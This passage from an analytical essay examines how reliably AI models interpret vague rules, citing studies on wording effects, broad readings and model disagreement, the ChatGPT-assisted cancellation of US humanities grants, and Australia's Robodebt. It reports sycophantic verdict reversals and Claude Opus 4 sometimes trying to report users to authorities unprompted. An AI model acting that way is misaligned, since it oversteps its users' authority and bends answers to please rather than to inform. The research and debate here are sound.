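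The founders could make the first answer final, or run each case many times and take the majority verdict. If a system calls an incident aggression in 60 per cent of runs, the majority of 101 runs will call it aggression about 98 per cent of the time. Taking the majority makes the outcome predictable, but anyone who sees only that verdict will not know that the runs were close to evenly split.

### Changing the wording

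Even a system that always gives the same answer to the same question may answer differently when somebody rephrases it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 open models and GPT-4, using 138 hypothetical insurance disputes like Newsom's and asking about each one in nine ways. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another offered "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or was not covered. Two offered a choice between A and B, with the options in opposite orders.

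A reader with a settled view of "landscaping" should reach the same conclusion whatever the wording. Of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, only nine produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. GPT-4 was the most consistent model.

That result probably exaggerates how unstable the models' readings of the terms were. Four of the nine wordings produced about two-thirds of the odd answers, and three of those four contained "not" or "disagree", which language models of that period often mishandled. A model that misses a "not" may interpret "landscaping" consistently and still give the wrong answer. Even without those four wordings, each model gave the same answer to all the remaining wordings in only about a third of cases. Purushothama and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and acknowledge that newer systems might do better.

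The researchers also compared the models with people, using a survey in which about 30 respondents judged each dispute. GPT-4 matched people most closely when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Using a cut-off fitted to the human data, its answers predicted the human majority in 83 per cent of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent.

More recent tests on small open models had similar results. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports that rewording a question about human rights cases, without changing the facts or the cited authority, altered between 14 and 23 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B answered 30 questions about contracts and gave the same answers to identical requests, but it changed seven of the 30 when the researchers asked for its answers in a different order. Across all the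 conditions, its answers to 20 questions never changed, and four of those answers were wrong.

Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. Using the same wording in every case would prevent this. But asking "Is this aggression?" may produce a different pattern of verdicts than asking "Is this peaceful?", so whoever chooses the wording may unintentionally widen or narrow the mandate.

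### Changing the surroundings

A model's answer also depends on what else is in the conversation. GPT-4 locked a couple in an elevator to protect them from a virus, but released them after the researchers told it that some time had passed, reasoning that keeping them confined might do more harm than good. This was a sensible response to a new fact, and an enforcer should take such facts into account.

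Arguments can change an AI system's verdict without adding any facts. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two Supreme Court cases, one about abortion and the other about race in university admissions. Both systems consistently changed their decisions when given standard counterarguments.

The usual arguments about abortion should not have been new to either system, because both had learned from texts full of them. Their reversals therefore differ from those of a human judge, who may properly change sides after hearing the other party. Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to give users whatever answer they seem to favour. If the night watchman had this tendency, the result of a dispute could depend on which state spoke last. The systems tested date from 2024, and later ones may be harder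 to sway.

Earlier cases are another kind of context that might affect how a model reads a vague term. The volunteers in Levari's experiments counted more shades as "blue" when blue dots became rare, and a model that sees its recent cases in one long conversation might similarly broaden a term when clear examples become rare. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same fishing dispute after fifty invasions and again after fifty uneventful patrols.

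### GPT-5 and the judges

On some legal questions, models have been far more uniform than judges. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o. Law students had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

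In 2026 they gave GPT-5 a more routine problem, which 61 federal judges had already faced in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. Two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. The French site Developpez.com describes the design in *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. Half the versions were set in a Wyoming court, where a firm rule requires the law of the place where the accident happened. The others were set in South Dakota, where a looser standard requires the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived.

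According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so in 52 per cent of cases. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party.

South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so the judges' score does not mean that half their decisions were mistakes. A judge who chose the law of the place where the accident happened may have thought it fairer or more relevant. Klerman and Spamann also acknowledged that their design makes it hard to separate the effect of having a rule or a standard from a judge's preference for one state's law. Still, the judges did not always follow even the firm rule.

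Posner and Saran think this apparent weakness of human judges may be a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Fuller's judge does this by letting the memorial truck into the park. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture. He noted that AI systems apply the law as rigidly as law students do, then asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

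Rigidity is useful in an enforcer with a narrow mandate because a system that follows precedent regardless of sympathy will not stretch "aggression" to cover a disfavored government's acts. But it would follow a broad precedent as faithfully as a narrow one. The experiment also gave GPT-5 legal doctrines to apply and used a problem with an accepted answer, so it is weak evidence of how the model would read a term that nobody has yet interpreted.

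The same experiment shows how much can change when an operator installs another model. Computertrends lists the share of cases in which each followed the law:

| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |

A court that replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would have changed the outcome of about half these cases. Most people would call that an improvement, since the new answers were correct. Where a term has no accepted meaning, a new version could change the reading just as abruptly, and there would be no right answer to check it against.

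### What an operator can fix

| Source of variation | What the operator can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and server load | Run its own copy of the model with repeatable software | A change of hardware or settings can alter answers |
| Wording | Ask every question in the same form | The chosen form may itself favour some answers |
| Surrounding material | Start afresh for each case and present evidence in a set order | The facts and the parties' arguments still have to vary |
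| New versions | Keep one version, and try any successor on old cases first | The old version falls behind, and old cases may not reveal how a new one handles new situations |

An operator that rents a model from a company can do less, because it does not control the hardware and may not know when the company has changed something. Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on four requests through Anthropic's own service but on none through Amazon's, although the version and settings were the same. The difference in verdicts could be chance, but the passages the model cited also varied much more through Anthropic's service.

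Keeping one version would be especially hard for the night watchman, because Neyman wants it to keep improving itself so that other AI systems can safely become more capable. Each improvement might change how it reads its own mandate, but the founders could not refuse them all without giving up that part of the plan.

A repeatable answer can still be a poor interpretation. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein distinguish a reliability gap, where models don't always give the same answer, from an epistemic gap, where even a consistent answer may not measure what ordinary people understand by a word. Better engineering can close the first gap, but closing the second requires evidence about people. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) goes further and questions the assumption, implicit in Newsom's query about landscaping, that a contested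 term has one correct meaning.

### Which way do the readings lean?

A perfectly repeatable system could still read its mandate too broadly. He and colleagues tested whether models tend to do this. They took 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rewrote each as a duty, such as "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security". They then asked five models whether the replies in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, complied with the rules. The models judged 1,000 conversations against all 56 rules, and the full set of 5,000 against only the five most disputed rules.

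For this test, each model judged each conversation three times, once with no guidance on how to interpret the rule, once told to read it broadly, and once told to read it narrowly. He and colleagues kept the conversations where the broad and narrow instructions produced opposite verdicts, and checked which of the two verdicts matched the one given without guidance. A model that always matched the broad reading would score +1, and one that always matched the narrow reading would score −1. A model that matched the broad reading on 70 of 100 conversations and the narrow reading on the other 30 would score +0.4.

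On average across the 56 rules, all five models leaned towards broad readings, some more strongly than others. But most models read "be ethical and moral, avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm" more narrowly. Broad readings dominated entirely for "minimize existential risks for humanity". Of the rules that He and colleagues single out, this is the closest to the night watchman's duty to prevent catastrophes.

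He et al. mention a possible real example of such a reading. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral", although the company had not explicitly told it to. A model could reach that behaviour by reading a duty to make humanity safer as permission to police individual users. He et al. caution that the behaviour is hard to trace to any particular principle.

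The general lean toward broad readings is suggestive evidence of a risk of mission creep, but "broad" in this study means reading a rule for its purpose, which does not always produce more violations. On a narrow reading, for example, a chatbot's cake recipe breaks a rule that every response must "minimize existential risks", because it does nothing to reduce them. On a broad reading, the recipe may comply because it is harmless, in which case an enforcer that read the rule broadly would have less to punish.

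The score also compares the model only with itself. If models changed their behaviour more when told to read narrowly than when told to read broadly, their usual behaviour would look broad even if most people thought it reasonable. A human panel judging the same conversations could show whether the models' readings were broader than the public's.

Finally, the five models were fairly small open ones from 2024 and 2025, with 27 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They judged chatbot replies, not the conduct of states. The newest models may lean less, or in the other direction.

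These results are compatible with GPT-5's rigid performance, because GPT-5 had established doctrines to follow, while the five models had a single general sentence and no previous decisions. A new enforcer would start in a position closer to that of the five models, which is another reason for its founders to supply a fixed set of approved examples.

### How much do models disagree?

He and colleagues also measured how often the five models disagreed with one another. They used entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of answers is. If a share *p* of the judges finds that a reply complies with a rule and the rest find that it does not, the entropy in bits is

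−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

With five judges there are only three possible levels of disagreement:

| Split among five judges | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | All agree | 0 |
| 4–1 | −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 | 0.97 |

Entropy is highest, at 1, when judges split evenly, which five judges can't do. One dissenter among five raises it to about 0.72. Entropy also doesn't show which reading had the majority, so it is the same whether four judges read a rule broadly and one narrowly, or the reverse.

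For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. For two rules the share was above 85 per cent. One required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other to recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. Because the study counts even a 4–1 split as disagreement, most of the models may still have agreed in many of these cases. But a founder installing only one of the five would want to know that another might rule differently.

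Instructions on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement. He and colleagues wrote 12 such instructions, based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes, and tested them on the five rules with the most disagreement. For all five, giving no method produced the highest or nearly the highest average entropy. Many methods helped with "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue", but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. These five rules also had the most room to improve because their initial disagreement was unusually high.

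Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement further, although in this test the panel was a single model that judged each conversation under all 12 methods. He and colleagues looked for conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9 (at least four of the 12 verdicts differed from the rest). In one version, a smaller model saw three of these conversations and proposed ten new wordings of the rule. The researchers kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In a second version, they trained the smaller model to reduce disagreement while making few changes to the text.

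The best rewrites worked very well by this measure, including on the 5,000 test conversations:

| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Average entropy before | Average entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and reputation | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
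| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An average of 0.413 is equivalent to the panel splitting 11–1 on every conversation. After the rewrite, the average was equivalent to an 11–1 split on about 8 per cent of conversations and unanimity on the rest.

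The first two rewrites turned a duty to support something into a ban on attacking it. Under the new wording, a cake recipe clearly doesn't have to denounce torture, but the change also alters what the rule requires. He et al. asked seven people to compare the old and new texts, and selected rewrites that most of them thought didn't substantially change the meaning.

The third rewrite is more worrying for anyone who wants a narrow mandate. "Harm to humanity" arguably covers more than "threats to humanity", so the procedure, which rewards agreement, may have brought all the methods into agreement by broadening the rule. He and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement does not guarantee that the rule still means what its makers intended. The founders of an enforcer could use the procedure to find ambiguities, but they would need to approve each new wording themselves.

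### Who chooses the model?

Coan and Surden argue that using AI to interpret a constitution does not remove the need for moral and political judgment, but moves it to other decisions, such as which system to use, how to phrase the question and what method to prescribe. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment".

Coan and Surden's simplest example is the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which says that no "Soldier" may be quartered in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked whether it would stop a state governor from moving into somebody's home. ChatGPT said no, because governors are not soldiers. Claude said the amendment also covers the forced housing of other government officials. Neither answer is plainly wrong. ChatGPT read "Soldier" literally, while Claude read it in light of the amendment's purpose. A judge who consulted only one of them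 might not have noticed that another reading was possible.

The prescribed method mattered as much in the cases about abortion and university admissions. When Coan and Surden specified no method, both systems followed the existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. They reached the same results when told to decide as liberal "living constitutionalists", who allow the Constitution's meaning to develop over time. When told to apply originalism, which looks to the meaning a text had when it was adopted, both systems overruled the precedents.

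Coan and Surden think people should compare AI with human judges for each task, not rule it out for courts, because human judges also have biases and may not know their own motives. Judgment can also be easier to inspect when it moves to an earlier stage. The founders of an enforcer could publish the model, the standing instructions and the form of each question, and anyone with access could run disputed cases through the system.

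But those choices would govern every case. He and colleagues point out that vague wording helps lawmakers agree, because each side can expect the meaning it prefers. The United States and China might sign a treaty against "aggression" for that reason. If they then tested candidate systems on a case such as Chinese police making arrests in Taiwan, each would probably favour the one that ruled its way, and they would have to negotiate the question the vague word had let them avoid.

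## What has happened when a machine applied one reading to every case?

Governments have used machines to apply one reading to large numbers of people. In 2025, two officials in the United States used ChatGPT to help choose humanities grants to cancel. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a much simpler program to decide which welfare recipients owed it money. Both governments lost in court, although the US government has appealed.

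### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and public education. Normally, outside experts review an application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, and in the examples he remembered, the recipient had broken the terms.

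In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to DEI and similar themes as high, medium, low or not applicable, but they cancelled none of them. In March, two staffers in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office for cutting spending, took over the review.

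In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, reconstructed what they did from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cancel among those NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications. The spreadsheet of requests had about 1,160 rows.

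ChatGPT answered yes for many projects that few people would connect with DEI. They included a museum pavilion for a whale skeleton, a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a project to digitise old Boston Pops concert recordings. News reports also highlighted a grant for a museum's heating and cooling system. Other projects had a clearer link, at least on a broad reading. One was a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, and another was about the Colfax massacre, the worst single outbreak of anti-Black violence in the Reconstruction era.

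Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, but he saw that some of the explanations were inadequate. On 1 April he urged Fox to spare any grant whose explanation showed no DEI component, but conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, in letters that carried McDonald's name.

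### How much did ChatGPT decide?

The 97 per cent figure in reports of the case appears to be the share of grants that DOGE chose to cancel, not the share that ChatGPT flagged. McMahon counts about 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists and about 40 Biden-era grants that survived, and 1,477 out of 1,517 is 97 per cent.

McMahon found that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it had marked them as DEI. That number may include some that NEH staff had rated, since the final lists combined their ratings with ChatGPT's answers. The other 400 or so grants on the lists had no DEI mark. In practice, a "yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, and neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with the answer. DOGE also cancelled grants for dating from the Biden years, so a "no" gave little protection.

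Much of the breadth came from the wording of the question. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture, history or identity, and Fox allowed only a yes or no answer. The descriptions made this worse, because applicants often use the language of inclusion whatever their subject. ChatGPT's stated reason for answering yes to the whaling museum was that it had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience.

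ChatGPT also contributed a reading of its own, since it did not always answer yes. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature, but yes for a series about Chinese American veterans. McMahon suggests that it may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please him. This would be the sycophancy that Coan and Surden saw when ChatGPT and Claude changed their answers in response to counterarguments. But ChatGPT could have inferred little from the repetition if Fox started a new conversation each time.

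Other models have leaned towards broad readings in tests, so ChatGPT might have read DEI broadly even if the question had been more careful. A researcher could test this by running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI and without the words "at all". If ChatGPT still labelled the whale skeleton as DEI, the model's own reading would be more to blame.

The staffers' aims came before any of this. Before they first met NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of that meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million still unspent, and suggested the government could take it back. McDonald understood that the staffers wanted as clean a slate as possible. Fox later testified that the Colfax documentary was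 DEI because it focused on "a singular race", so on that grant his reading was as broad as ChatGPT's.

Even if ChatGPT had answered "no" more often, DOGE would probably have cancelled most of these grants. ChatGPT's contribution was to supply reasons far faster than two people could have written them without it.

### How the grants reached a court

Recipients learned from the letters that they had lost their money, but not that ChatGPT had helped to select them. One version cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, and asserted without details that the grant failed to comply with its terms. The loss was still enough to let them sue, because a writer who has lost most of a $60,000 grant can easily show harm. Scholarly societies could sue on their members' behalf, but the American Historical Association explained that each society needed to document harm to at least one member.

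The first lawsuit came within a month. On 25 July 2025, McMahon temporarily suspended the cancellations for all affected recipients, before the court had any details of ChatGPT's role. The government had at first produced only 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December the judge ordered it to hand over more, including material from DOGE. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. Those documents and the staffers' testimony revealed the method.

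McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026. They violated the First Amendment by punishing grant recipients for viewpoints the government disliked or for a perceived association with the previous administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to select projects for cancellation. Congress had also never given DOGE any power over NEH grants.

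The government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. McMahon replied that the labels were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. If agencies could blame their software, they would have a reason not to find out how it interprets a rule.

However, the judge did not have to decide how broadly to read "DEI". The government may not withdraw this kind of grant because of its viewpoint, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if the labels had been accurate. If DOGE had been applying a lawful rule and ChatGPT had misread one word in it, the recipients would have needed a different argument, and perhaps evidence about each project.

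The uniform procedure did help the grant recipients sue together. In 2011, the Supreme Court refused to let a huge group of Walmart employees do so, because local supervisors had made the disputed decisions at their own discretion. At NEH, the same people had put every grant through the same process within weeks, so McMahon could let one lawsuit cover all the recipients and set aside every cancellation at once. In the dispute over immigration detention, by contrast, most detainees have had to bring their own cases.

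The correction is not yet final. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* also records that the scholarly societies had separately appealed a year earlier over claims that McMahon dismissed. McMahon's order did not require the government to pay the grants immediately, because claims for money owed under a contract generally belong in another court.

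### Robodebt

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only an annual total. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared those totals with what people had reported. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, or did not reply, the department spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income. The scheme, which came to be known as Robodebt, involved no language model and hardly any interpretation.

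Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The student therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits and receives a demand for repayment.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment if someone earned most of their income while claiming. But these errors did not cancel out the false debts, because the department sent demands only where the average suggested a debt. The rule was simple and repeatable, but it produced false debts on a large scale.

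Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they had generally asked employers for records first. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. After the department moved the process online in 2016, inquiries rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from some 381,000 people. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

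The Royal Commission found that the first warnings came before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that using averages in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in early 2015 still indicated that no new law was needed.

### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

People could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, held that an average alone could not prove a debt. Carney ruled the same way in four more cases that year, and other members reached similar conclusions.

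These rulings helped the people who had brought the cases, but the department went on averaging everyone else's income. A tribunal decision did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal's first level heard these disputes in private and did not publish the results, so other people with Robodebt letters had no easy way to learn that someone had already won.

The department could have appealed Carney's rulings to the tribunal's second level, which did publish decisions. Those decisions were not binding precedents, but either side could then have taken the legal question to the Federal Court, whose answer would have bound the department. The department did not appeal, people who won had no reason to, and those who lost often did not know they had a legal argument. Justice Kagan raised a similar problem in the argument over nationwide injunctions.

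From late 2016, recipients and journalists showed publicly that many of the debts were wrong, and a Senate committee held an inquiry in 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme that year, but the report concentrated on how fairly the department was running it. The public debate was therefore mostly about errors and hardship, and the tribunal members' argument that the method had no legal basis got little attention.

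In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated the debt as zero, which removed much of the reason for a ruling. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay an alleged debt. The government conceded before trial, and on 27 November 2019 the court declared, with the government's consent, that the averaged income could not support the debt.

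The government had announced a week earlier that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. In May 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million.

### Comparing the two corrections

| | US humanities grants | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | A few weeks of review, then three days of letters | Began in 2015; up to 20,000 inquiries a week by late 2016 |
| Who objected early | NEH's acting chair | Government lawyers, then recipients and tribunal members |
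| What let people go to court | The loss of a grant | A debt, and in Amato's case a seized tax refund |
| First ruling against the government | July 2025, after less than four months | March 2017, unpublished |
| Relief for everyone affected | Temporary in July 2025; permanent in May 2026, under appeal | November 2019, over three years after the online system began |

Robodebt lasted longer even though more people knew that something was wrong, partly because each person had less at stake and less help. Murphy's figures imply an average claim of about A$4,000. That is a lot of money for someone on benefits, but far too little to justify the cost of a Federal Court case. As a result, many people paid the claim. The American recipients had lost larger sums and had national associations behind them. They also challenged a single event, which made it harder for the government to settle with one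 person and carry on with the rest.

The larger difference was in how the disagreement was handled. In both countries, somebody who knew the subject rejected the reading early on. NEH staff had marked grants as having no connection with DEI, and ChatGPT then flagged many of them. Fox had both sets of answers in his spreadsheet, a conflict close to a circuit split, but he was looking for grants to cancel and took the broader answer. McDonald also objected but lacked the power to insist, and Carney had power only over the debt in front of him.

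Disagreement protected people once there was a public way to bring it to someone who could change the reading for everybody. McMahon could suspend 1,400 cancellations with one order, and anyone could read the reasons. If the tribunal had published Carney's first ruling, other recipients could have relied on the same argument from March 2017, and a test case might have reached the Federal Court much sooner. Publication alone might not have stopped the department, which could still have settled each case quietly. Stopping it would have required a binding ruling or a minister willing to act.

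People chose the reading in both cases, and neither machine had a mandate of its own. Fox wrote the question for ChatGPT, and Australian officials decided to count an average as proof. Fox or the officials could have stopped at any time. The two cases therefore cannot show whether an AI system would broaden a mandate if it were free to interpret one, or whether a more capable system would make such crude mistakes. A good system in Fox's position might have asked what "DEI" meant before answering.

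These cases are better evidence of what it takes to undo a reading after a machine has applied it to everyone. Undoing it would be harder with an enforcer like the night watchman. McMahon was able to have officials questioned under oath, obtain their spreadsheets and order the government to withdraw its letters. A state that objected to the night watchman's reading of "aggression" would need somebody with the same powers over the night watchman.

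## When would one interpreter do less damage than many?

People who lost humanities grants got temporary relief in under four months, while many people with Robodebt letters waited years. Whether these delays count against a single interpreter depends on how long mistakes by many separate officials would have lasted and how many cases they would have affected. A small model can compare the two, but its inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real enforcer.

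- An enforcer decides 100,000 cases a year. Every case turns on one vague term, and would come out differently under the correct reading and an overbroad one.
- Each interpreter adopts a reading at the start and keeps it until somebody corrects it. There is a 20 per cent chance that the reading is overbroad, and nobody reads the term too narrowly.
- Either one interpreter decides every case, or twelve decide equal shares without influencing one another.
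- Every wrong decision does the same amount of harm.

### The same average, a different spread

Both arrangements produce 20,000 wrong decisions a year on average (20 per cent of 100,000), but the single interpreter gets either every case wrong or none. Among the twelve, each overbroad reading adds about 8,333 wrong decisions, so the total is usually between those extremes.

| Wrong decisions in a year | Chance with one interpreter | Chance with twelve |
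|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 7% |
| Some, up to half | 0 | 93% |
| More than half, but not all | 0 | 0.4% |
| All 100,000 | 20% | 1 in 244 million |

The economist Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, found the same pattern in political authority. Sah compared dividing authority to splitting a fortune among several investment managers who act independently. The expected return stays the same, but very good and very bad results become rarer. On this view, highly centralised states should include both striking successes, such as Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, and disasters, such as Uganda under Idi Amin.

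The twelve interpreters also reveal that the term is in dispute. They agree only if all of them are right or all of them are wrong, so the chance that they visibly disagree is

1 − 0.8¹² − 0.2¹² ≈ 93%.

If they do all agree, they are almost certainly right. The chance of a shared mistake is then about 1 in 17 million.

### What copying does

Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that all twelve adopt one interpreter's reading, because they defer to the first ruling or a superior imposes it. They still make 20,000 wrong decisions a year on average, but the chance of visible disagreement falls from 93 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the chance that they are all wrong together rises to 18 per cent. An observer also learns almost nothing from their agreement, because a unanimous reading is now wrong 19.8 per cent of the time, barely less often than a single interpreter's.

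Courts can end up in this position through an informational cascade, without any order from above. In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) modelled such cascades among appeals courts and warned that a shared mistake may survive because higher courts rarely review questions on which lower courts agree. Their real-world example is a law that six appeals courts had upheld before the Supreme Court found one of its basic provisions unconstitutional.

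Real courts disagree much less than the model's interpreters. In Taboni's data, five or six appeals courts typically ruled on a new question, and they split on 35 per cent of questions. Five independent interpreters with a 20 per cent chance of error would split on 67 per cent. Copying on about half the questions would explain the gap, but so would a lower chance of error, around 8 per cent. Taboni's evidence that dissenting courts tend to rule early suggests that copying, or at least persuasion, explains some of the gap.

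Twelve AI systems from different companies would not be independent either. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), when leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better, their errors had an average correlation of 0.42. If the same correlation held for reading a mandate, and worked like a 42 per cent chance that all twelve copy one reading, they would visibly disagree about 54 per cent of the time. The study's leading models were more accurate than its open ones, but they shared more of their remaining errors.

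*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

Human officials share errors too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of one algorithm across a whole field partly for this reason. They note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so different managers' judgments are not independent. The twelve independent interpreters are therefore a best case for dispersal.

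### How long can a mistake last?

The model also needs a way to correct mistakes. Suppose a third of disagreements are settled after three years and the rest persist, roughly as Beim and Rader found for circuit splits. Suppose also that every settlement is correct and all twelve interpreters follow it immediately.

Without correction, the twelve would make 200,000 wrong decisions in ten years. Settlements prevent the last seven years of mistakes in a third of cases, which eliminates about 47,000 wrong decisions and leaves about 153,000.

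A single interpreter produces no disagreement that could reveal its mistakes, so people have to find them another way. It makes an average of 20,000 wrong decisions for each year it takes them to find and fix a mistaken reading. It therefore does less damage than the twelve if that takes less than about 7.7 years.

That break-even point is the average life of a mistake among the twelve. A third of their mistakes last three years and two-thirds last the full ten. The caseload and the 20 per cent chance of error cancel out, as long as they are the same under both arrangements. Over twenty years, though, the break-even point would rise to 14.3 years, because most disagreements never end.

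Some single readings have lasted longer than 7.7 years. The patent court's test for attorney's fees lasted nine years, as did the surveillance court's reading of "relevant" before an appeals court rejected it. Robodebt lasted less than five years. These readings were all disputed, so they may not be typical.

The Supreme Court provides a longer record, because it has the last word on federal statutes unless Congress changes the text. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) measured how long Congress took to override the Court's readings. The median was 4.64 years. The mean was 11.39 years, pulled up by a few very old decisions, including one from 1806 that Congress overrode in 2005. Most overrides also update old policy rather than correct a mistake. When Congress mainly wanted to correct a bad interpretation,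 the median was just under two and a half years and the mean was four.

The four-year figure is well under 7.7 years, but it leaves out bad readings that Congress never fixed. If Congress corrects some mistakes after four years on average and leaves the rest in place for the full ten, it must correct at least 39 per cent of all mistakes for the single interpreter to do less damage. Christiansen and Eskridge also found that overrides became much rarer after 1998.

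In their study, Congress was much less likely to override a decision that a federal agency defended, and more likely to override one that had narrowed federal regulation, except in tax and intellectual property. These are correlations, but they suggest that a broad reading may last longest when it suits the agency that enforces it.

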